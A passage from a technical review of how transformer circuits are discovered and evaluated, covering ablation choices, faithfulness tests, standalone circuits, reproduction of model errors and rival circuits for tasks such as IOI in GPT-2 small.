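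Attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effect of replacing an edge's activation $a$ with its corrupted value $\tilde a$:

$$\text{effect} \approx (\tilde a - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the chosen measure $L$ changes as the activation starts to change. One calculation provides the gradients for all the edges, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. The estimate assumes the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation, but it often doesn't. It also scores each edge as if all the others were intact, so it can miss parts that compensate for each other when one is disabled.

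Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, avoid deciding on edges one by one. They give every edge a dial $z$ between 0 and 1, and a component receives

$$z\,a + (1 - z)\,\tilde a$$

from each earlier component. At 1 the edge carries its normal activation, and at 0 it carries the corrupted one. Training adjusts all the dials together, to keep the output close to the full model's while turning off as many edges as possible. At the end, the method rounds each dial to 0 or 1. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, the resulting circuit was as faithful as the one from the next-best method, with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, the method found circuits that matched the model's performance on logical expressions with less than 0.04% of the edges, or fewer than 1,600.

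Newer methods combine or extend these ideas. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching to narrow down the edges before it prunes them, which makes the search 46% faster than the methods it was compared with. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* learns which parts to remove at several scales at once, from whole blocks to single neurons.

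An algorithm that searches for the most faithful circuit may find one that fits the examples used in the search by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore tested their circuits on separate prompts, which earlier work had not usually done.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer.

| Choice | Options |
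|---|---|
| Scale of the parts | Heads and MLPs, separate inputs to each head, neurons or learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt or random noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those outside the circuit's stated positions |
| Direction | Destroy information on a normal prompt, or restore it on a corrupted one |
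| Target | The circuit or its complement |

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then retested the IOI circuit with different choices. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, which means it favoured the wrong name.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, as did ablating the complement without regard to token position. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but their test left all the connections between those heads in place. When Miller and colleagues kept only the connections in the description, at the stated positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find the result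 worrying because this test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed.

The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first in the prompt, and when the researchers used more prompts to calculate the means. The score depended too on whether they averaged the leads before calculating the percentage recovered, or calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose the right name's lead on two prompts is 1 and 5 in the model, and 2 and 4 in the circuit. The average lead is 3 in both, so the circuit recovers 100%. But it recovers 200% on the first prompt and 80% on the second, for an average of 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and averaging the percentages gave higher scores for their circuit.

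These results show how much the 87% depends on the conditions of the test, though they don't make it wrong. The circuit's description can settle some of the choices. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level of edges if its description specifies edges, and at particular positions if it specifies those. The replacement value is harder to choose because it affects what the circuit has to do.

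### What the complement still contributes

The tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of x's shows why. An MLP marks each x with 1 and every other character with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position:

| Input | y | x | z | x | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The head also needs information about which characters come earlier in the sequence. It gets this from an edge that runs directly from the input, and it uses only the positions from that edge.

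Resample ablation leaves the positions unchanged, so the circuit doesn't need this edge. Zero ablation, however, removes the positions. If the head then averaged over all five characters at every position, it would always output 0.4, which is correct only at the last position.

The correct circuit includes this edge for zero ablation but not for resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues treated the circuit with the edge as correct but searched for it with resample ablation, and their algorithms seemed to perform poorly. When they used zero ablation instead, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues kept resample ablation and treated the circuit without the edge as correct. All three algorithms they tested recovered that circuit perfectly.

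The same thing happens in language models. Mean and resample ablation disturb only what varies between prompts, so the complement in the IOI experiment still provides constant information, such as the fact that a name should come next. The heads in the circuit may not work properly without this information. The 26 heads, the MLPs and these constants together produced 87% of the model's lead. The constants can't indicate which name is right, because they are averages over prompts with unrelated names. The result is therefore still good evidence that the heads and MLPs determine the choice between "Mary" and "John", as long as the rest of the model provides its usual background.

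Resampled activations can also lower a circuit's score. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that helps to recall which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they resample-ablated the entire model, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation but did far better under mean ablation. This result doesn't refute the claim of the researchers who found the circuit, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

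In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how much these replacements change the activations on GPT-2 small's edges. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On IOI prompts, the similarity between the original and the replacement was 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for activations from a corrupted prompt. It was 0.597 for a completely different sentence.

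They conclude that ablated edges may still carry a lot of information about the task. The high similarity shows that a circuit under test usually receives nearly normal activations from parts that are supposed to be disabled. It doesn't prove their conclusion by itself, since the small remaining difference could be exactly the information about the names.

Zero ablation would remove these activations, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) replied in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the same work, that the noise probably came from weaknesses in the circuits rather than from the zeros. Finding circuits that work when everything else is set to zero would support this explanation.

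### Circuits that work alone

Yu and colleagues did this with a method called DiscoGP. Like edge pruning, it learns which edges to keep, but it sets the others to zero. It also sets most of the weights inside the remaining components to zero. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the full model's answer. The second is low when the complement alone does no better than guessing. The third is low when the circuit is small. The two $\lambda$ values weight the second and third terms.

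On IOI, the resulting standalone circuit chose the right name 100% of the time. It used 2.03% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 660, and 1.79% of the weights outside the embedding and unembedding. The table compares its accuracy with that of circuits found by ACDC and attribution patching, with everything outside each circuit set to zero.

| Task | Guessing | ACDC | Attribution patching | DiscoGP |
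|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 50% | 51.6% | 58.3% | 100% |
| "himself" or "herself" | 50% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 98.5% |
| "themselves" or "herself" | 50% | 81.0% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| "this sketch" or "this sketches" | 50% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 95.3% |
| Recalling facts | about 0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 93.1% |

The ACDC circuit for IOI does no better than guessing when it runs alone. Wang and colleagues found a different circuit by hand, so this result doesn't directly refute their claim. The comparison also favours DiscoGP, the only one of the three methods that searches with zero ablation. On grammar, the circuits from the other two methods still work fairly well alone, so a circuit found by patching doesn't always depend heavily on the rest of the model.

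Removing weights changes the insides of the components, so the result may no longer be a part of GPT-2 small. In the 2024 version of their work, Yu and colleagues also removed only edges. The resulting circuit kept 2.97% of the edges and still got 100% on IOI. It included all 12 MLPs, which suggests that Wang and colleagues' decision to leave the MLPs running made a large difference. It also had more heads in the early layers than the ACDC circuit, and fewer in the later layers.

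Standalone circuits can sometimes be combined. Yu and colleagues merged pairs of circuits for different grammatical tasks by keeping every edge and weight from either one. The merged circuits scored between 80% and 100% on the original tasks. This is some evidence that the circuits are separate working parts, since the extra edges and weights from one could easily have disrupted the other.

To check completeness, Yu and colleagues set the IOI circuit to zero and ran the rest of the model, which scored 49.2%, about chance level. The rest of the model as a whole therefore can't do the task, but a part of it might still be able to. For example, in the three-unit network whose output is $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, removing $v_3$ leaves two units that cancel out, so the output is 0. Yet $v_1$ alone gives the right output for every input from 0 to 1.

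A standalone circuit is the strongest evidence so far that a part is sufficient, because the rest of the model can't supply any constants. However, the accuracy score for IOI compares only the two names, so a circuit could score 100% even if it gave most of the probability to a word that isn't a name. The search also selects whatever works when everything else is zero, which never happens in the intact model, so the model may not normally use the circuit for IOI even though the circuit can do it.

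### Circuits made of neurons

The circuits above mostly consist of heads and MLPs, and one MLP in a large model contains thousands of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, then tested the top neurons on 40 new pairs.

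They scored faithfulness on a scale where an entirely ablated set of neurons gets 0 and the full model gets 1. Their completeness score is

$$\frac{\bar m_{M \setminus C} - \bar m_\varnothing}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\varnothing}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average lead of the right verb form over the wrong one, and $M \setminus C$ is the model with the circuit ablated. On this measure, the best score is 0, because it means that ablating the circuit is as bad as ablating every neuron. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons.

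Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features from MLPs. Many researchers had used such features because they expected neuron circuits to be much larger. Earlier comparisons built circuits from the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream, and those circuits were about 100 times as large. Neurons are also better suited to claims about parts and wholes because they belong to the model, whereas an autoencoder is a separate network that reproduces the model's activations imperfectly.

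The 200 neurons still depend on other parts of the model to do the task, though. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation, so the other neurons still supplied their average activations. They also ablated only MLP neurons, which left every attention head running. Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads and left the MLPs running. In both experiments, the small number includes only the kind of component that the researchers ablated.

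The connections between neurons are harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the connections that seemed least important, but they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness score above 80%.

They also traced how an instruction-following version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with large estimated effects and sorted 23 of them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening or weakening the neurons in five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. That neuron affects the answer, but it depends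 on other parts of the model to identify the state.

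## Evidence from individual inputs, errors and new prompts

Faithfulness scores are usually averages, and an average can hide more than small mismatches. In this made-up example, a positive lead means that the right name wins:

| Prompt | Model's lead | Circuit's lead | Model's answer | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | Wrong | Right |
| Average | 1 | 1 | | |

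The circuit recovers 100% of the model's average lead, yet it gives the opposite answer on every prompt.

The IOI circuit does far better than this, but how closely it matches GPT-2 small varies a lot between prompts. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage recovered on each prompt separately, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own lead is close to zero. If the model leads by 0.01 and the circuit by 2, the circuit "recovers" 20,000%. These extreme scores therefore matter much less than the spread among ordinary prompts.

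### The worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which circuits perform worst. They tested circuits found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, a task in which a small transformer must name the next argument in a partly written description of a Python function. They used resample ablation on a million pairs of prompts, with the second prompt in each pair supplying the replacement activations.

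They measured the mismatch with KL divergence. If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of $k$ means the circuit gives that name a probability of $e^{-k}$. In the "matched" test, the second prompt kept details that shouldn't matter, such as the place and the object in an IOI prompt. In the "unmatched" test, the second prompt could be any prompt of the right type.

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: worst | Unmatched: mean | Unmatched: worst |
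|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

When the model is certain of a name, the matched IOI figures correspond to the circuit giving that name a probability of 55% on average and about 1 in 7,000 at worst. The prompts on which the circuit does badly look ordinary. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the last sentence begins "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob", by a wide margin.

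Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. But four of the ten worst unmatched combinations involved a basketball, and the prompts used only eight objects, so romance may not be the explanation.

The Greater-Than circuit performed much better. One of the prompts on which it matched the model worst was "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", which the model completed with "30" and the circuit with "21". Both completions are valid because 1530 and 1521 come after 1520.

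### Matching right answers and matching mistakes

Zhang and colleagues measured how often circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. For each prompt, they recorded which of a fixed set of candidate answers the model ranked highest. They then calculated each circuit's correct agreement, the percentage of the model's right answers that the circuit also gave, and its error agreement, the percentage of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gave.

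GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuits did as follows, where a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit's average lead equals the model's:

| Source of the circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
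| EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

IOI has only two candidates, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the right answer. The 26-head circuit was therefore right on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. These prompts are so rare that the circuit still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. Choosing between the candidates at random would reproduce half of the errors, which is more than any of these circuits did, but it would also miss half of the right answers.

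The three search algorithms searched for circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, rather than circuits that gave correct answers. The resulting circuits still failed to reproduce most of the model's errors.

Resample ablation raised error agreement on IOI to between 17.6% and 51.4%, but lowered correct agreement to between 91.2% and 97.8%. The EAP-IG circuit, which keeps about a fifth of the model's edges, had the highest error agreement.

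The results were more mixed on Docstring, where the model is wrong on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. Resample ablation reduced this gap to 8.2 percentage points, but mainly because the circuit matched only 47.2% of the right answers. The EAP-IG circuit had no such gap, matching 65.6% of right answers and 69.4% of errors under mean ablation, and 66.3% of each under resample ablation. So a circuit can match right answers and errors equally well, though this one disagrees with the model on about a third of prompts.

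Zhang and colleagues also tested six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing circuit methods. One used subtraction, and five used multiple-choice science questions from the ARC test, which has an easy and a challenging version. The gap between how often circuits matched the model's right answers and how often they matched its errors varied with circuit size. On the challenging questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma 2 2B's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its errors. The model had wrongly answered 38% of the questions used in the search, so the algorithm had plenty of errors to learn from.

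### Whether errors are just harder to match

When a model makes a mistake, its top two answers often have similar scores, so a slight disturbance can change which one ranks first. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had almost the same gap between the top two scores.

On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit and ablation method. It fell from 46 points to 22 for the EAP-IG circuit under resample ablation, but only from 84 to 80 for the 26 heads under mean ablation.

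On the science questions, close margins explained more of the gap between the circuits' match rates for right answers and errors. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's edges matched 80.0% of the model's right answers on the challenging questions and 54.9% of its errors. It matched only 46.7% of the right answers with close margins, so the gap reversed for those answers. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easy questions.

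Another possibility is that the search gives too little weight to errors because they are rare. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC on IOI, giving errors half of the total weight. Under mean ablation, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because the model answers most prompts correctly, overall agreement on the usual mix of prompts would fall from about 98% to 91%.

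They also tried taking the replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong. This also raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the wrong name's logit raised it at least as much, even though a constant carries no information about what caused any particular mistake. Higher error agreement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the cause of the model's mistakes, unless the increase is larger than simple adjustments like this one produce.

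### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next looked for what the 26-head circuit lacks. They searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position and added 63 to the circuit's original 26. They then tested the enlarged circuit under mean ablation on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model gets wrong.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.34% | 14.2% |
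| Original, with a constant added to the wrong name's logit | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| Original, with random additions of the same kind | Not given | 17.3% to 41.3% |
| Original, with the 63 chosen additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

The chosen additions reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 right answers. They did far better than the constant and the random additions, so the improvement doesn't come just from making the circuit larger or more likely to pick the wrong name. But the circuit is now more than three times as large and still fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors.

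One of the recovered errors is on "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model completes with "Courtney". The restored heads carry information about the object, "bone", and this information changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney". When the researchers put only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit made 120 of the 137 errors. When they replaced the information about the object with the corresponding information for "snack", the extended circuit got 107 of the 137 prompts right.

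This supports the suggestion by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that the object affects the choice of name, although a bone is not a romantic object. A second route runs through five heads in the first layer, which change how later heads retrieve the right name. Altering only that route reproduced 35 of the errors.

The 26 heads are therefore involved in the model's mistakes as well as its successes. The original circuit doesn't reproduce these errors, mostly because its heads don't receive some of their usual inputs.

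*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "error circuit" as a small set of units whose removal corrects a model's mistakes without spoiling its right answers. The researchers found one containing 1.4% of the units they searched, and retraining only those units raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 6.0% to 75.5%. This is good evidence that changing the units can correct the mistakes, but it doesn't test whether the units would make the same mistakes without the rest of the model.

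### Performing a task and reproducing a model

A part performs a task if it gives the right answers, but it reproduces the model only if it matches the model's answers, including its errors. When a prompt has several right answers, the part and the model can both be right and still differ, as with "30" and "21" on the Greater-Than prompt.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the IOI circuit can perform the task better than the model it comes from. They inserted clauses such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names are repeated and removing repeated names would leave no answer.

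| Prompts | Model's average lead | Circuit's average lead | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better because the ablation used to test it effectively marks which name is wrong. In the full model, some heads respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and one S-inhibition head divides its attention between them. During the circuit test, the heads that detect repeated names run normally only at the second "John", so the circuit suppresses "John" and barely detects that "Mary" has also occurred twice.

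Someone who wanted a small program for choosing names might prefer this circuit to GPT-2 small. But using it to predict how GPT-2 small handles these prompts would give misleading results, because the full model's confidence in the answer is much lower.

### Formal tests of circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideals for circuits into statistical tests:

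- **Equivalence:** The circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts and lower on the rest. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** When the circuit is off, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge from the circuit should usually matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

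*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied the tests to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers. The table gives the results.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
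| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test, but the test ignores how far a circuit's lead is from the model's. A circuit whose lead was always 0.01 below the model's would fail. The made-up circuit that always gives the opposite answer would pass, because its lead is higher than the model's on one prompt and lower on the other. So the test doesn't reliably show whether a part does what the whole model does on individual prompts.

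Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is strong evidence that the circuits weren't found by luck. Yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

They were more sceptical of tests that remove a circuit and measure the damage. On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing activations with those from a similar prompt did less damage when applied to the entire model than when applied to the circuit alone. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

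### Consistency across inputs and specificity to a task

A circuit that passes tests of necessity and sufficiency may still poorly describe how a model does a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore proposes two further criteria. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on most prompts for the task. It is specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

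They studied five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and Boolean logic. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each part mattered and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. With EAP-IG, the results were:

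| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by zero-ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. The IOI neuron circuit was an exception, since ablating it didn't change the models' accuracy on the task. A second method of estimating importance often chose different parts but produced the same contrast.

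The larger parts probably overlap because many of them are useful for almost every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Li and Subramani point out that this overlap may be a strength of the model rather than a flaw in the circuits, because operations that work in many contexts could help it handle new ones.

A circuit with low specificity can still be sufficient for addition, because the same components could be sufficient for several tasks. But "the addition circuit" is a misleading name if removing the circuit for Boolean logic harms addition just as much. The name better suits the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, because ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

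### Whether success on a narrow task is enough

A defender of these circuits could say that they are meant to explain how a model succeeds at a narrow task, not to reproduce its mistakes. Wang and colleagues, for example, wanted to know how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object. On this view, the effect of the word "bone" is interference from the rest of the model, and a circuit that matches 99.5% of the right answers is adequate for that purpose.

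When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the prompts with extra names, both circuits they found included all 26 heads from the original. Their edges overlapped with the original's by 92% and 85%. The 26 heads therefore seem to help the model succeed on more prompts than the ones Wang and colleagues used to find them.

But the errors occur on the same kinds of prompt as the successes, and most of those that Zhang and colleagues traced pass through the circuit's own S-inhibition heads. The errors are only partly interference from outside the circuit, because the outside information works by changing what the circuit's heads do. Restricting the claim to the prompts that the model gets right also has a practical drawback, since someone would have to run the whole model to identify those prompts.

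Circuits also sometimes fail where the model succeeds. Under resample ablation, the 26 heads missed nearly 9% of the right answers on IOI, and the hand-found Docstring circuit missed more than half. The model also gave the right name on all the IOI prompts that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso listed as the circuit's worst.

The task may also have to be defined more narrowly than its name suggests. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed features such as the number of people in an IOI prompt, or whether a sentence was active or passive, and searched for a circuit on each version. They then tested each circuit on the other version's prompts. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked about as well as the one found on those prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, both circuits did so in 3 of 21 pairs.

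In another task, a model is given a list of which object is in which box and must output the object in one of them. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for this task in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object listed. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. These results support the claim that the circuit does what the model does when recalling the first object in a list, but not when recalling objects from a list in general.

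## Evidence from searching for rival circuits

Even when a circuit matches a model on a well-defined set of prompts, another circuit in the same model may match the model just as well. Researchers often write about "the" IOI circuit, and a search algorithm normally returns one circuit at a time, so readers can easily assume that only one exists. Several recent papers test this assumption by looking for rivals.

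### Counting every circuit in a small network

A complete search is feasible only in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

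Méloux and colleagues next tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can often be interpreted as more than one gate. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "on" and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. They kept the combinations of gates that were consistent throughout a circuit, and found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out the steps. They found 159 matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

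Some of these explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network. In several of them, a neuron receives two signals: P, which is on unless both inputs are 1, and Q, which is on only if both inputs are 0. One interpretation describes the neuron as "P or Q" and another as just "P". But Q is never on without P, so the two descriptions always agree. If interpretations count as different only when they give some neuron different values on at least one of the four possible inputs, the 24 reduce to six. Likewise, two of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless connection. The totals therefore exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, although this circuit still has more than one.

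The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger but also perform far more tasks.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only ten neurons, contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

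### Two IOI circuits with little in common

GPT-2 small has too many edges for anyone to check every circuit, so Chen and colleagues searched for rivals on purpose. They used DiscoGP, the method that finds standalone circuits, to get a first circuit $R$. They then ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing edges:

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $p_e$ is roughly the probability that the search keeps edge $e$. The search produced the following pair on IOI.

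| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

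The last row of the table is puzzling. B alone is always right, and the complement of A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet that complement does slightly worse than guessing.

One possible explanation is that B needs some of the 96 shared edges. Another is that the rest of A's complement, which includes about 30,000 edges that were set to zero when B ran alone, interferes with B. The three-unit network with output $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$ shows that such interference can affect even circuits that share nothing. On inputs from 0 to 1, $v_1$ and $v_3$ each work alone, but each fails inside the other's complement because $v_2$ cancels it.

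DiscoGP may tend to find pairs like this because it selects for circuits whose complements fail. Running B without the shared edges, and running the complement of A with those edges restored, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

Chen and colleagues contrast their circuits with backup heads, which contribute more after an ablation. They think A and B are both active when the model runs normally. The accuracy scores don't establish this, because each circuit was tested with everything else set to zero.

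### Twenty circuits and three edges

Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for IOI, with an average accuracy of 99.6% and about 930 edges each. Together the circuits used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Even without the overlap penalty, the circuits found by 20 searches from different random starting points shared only 20 edges. The researchers conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

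The paper's own results suggest that there is a small circuit. Twenty random circuits of this size would together cover about 14,300 edges and almost certainly have no edge in common, so the real circuits use a much smaller set of edges. More importantly, the 11 edges that the real circuits share get over 90% of IOI prompts right on their own.

The researchers tested subsets of those 11 and found a circuit of three edges that is right 86.7% of the time. It is a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output.

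This head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, because they lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives nothing that could direct its attention, so it should attend equally to every word so far. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary". That is probably how such a small circuit picks "Mary". In the intact model, the same head mostly attends to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the circuit often gives the model's answer by a method that the model doesn't use.

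Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. When they removed any one of them from the full model, accuracy stayed above 99%. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The three-edge circuit on its own, however, would have no path from input to output if it lost even one edge. Since the first removal already breaks that path in the full model, the further drop after the second must come from other paths that use the same edges.

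The three edges are harder to avoid as a group. When the researchers prohibited all three, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. But if the right name always comes first, a circuit can choose it without detecting which name is repeated. Success on the separate halves is therefore weak evidence that the full task can be done in other ways.

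### Stricter targets leave fewer rivals

Other search methods also return different circuits for the same task. For example, when ACDC checked the heads within a layer in different orders, it returned IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges common to all of them.

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits with edge pruning. When they trained circuits only to give the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 6.4%. When they trained circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. For Docstring, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%. So some of the rival circuits perform the task without closely reproducing the model's output, and requiring a closer match excludes them.

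The paper also gives a mathematical argument that rivals should be common. Suppose that each component adds a fixed amount to the output. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of components that two different circuits must eventually produce nearly the same total. Roughly, the proof needs

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\frac{2sB}{\delta} + 1\right)^{D}$$

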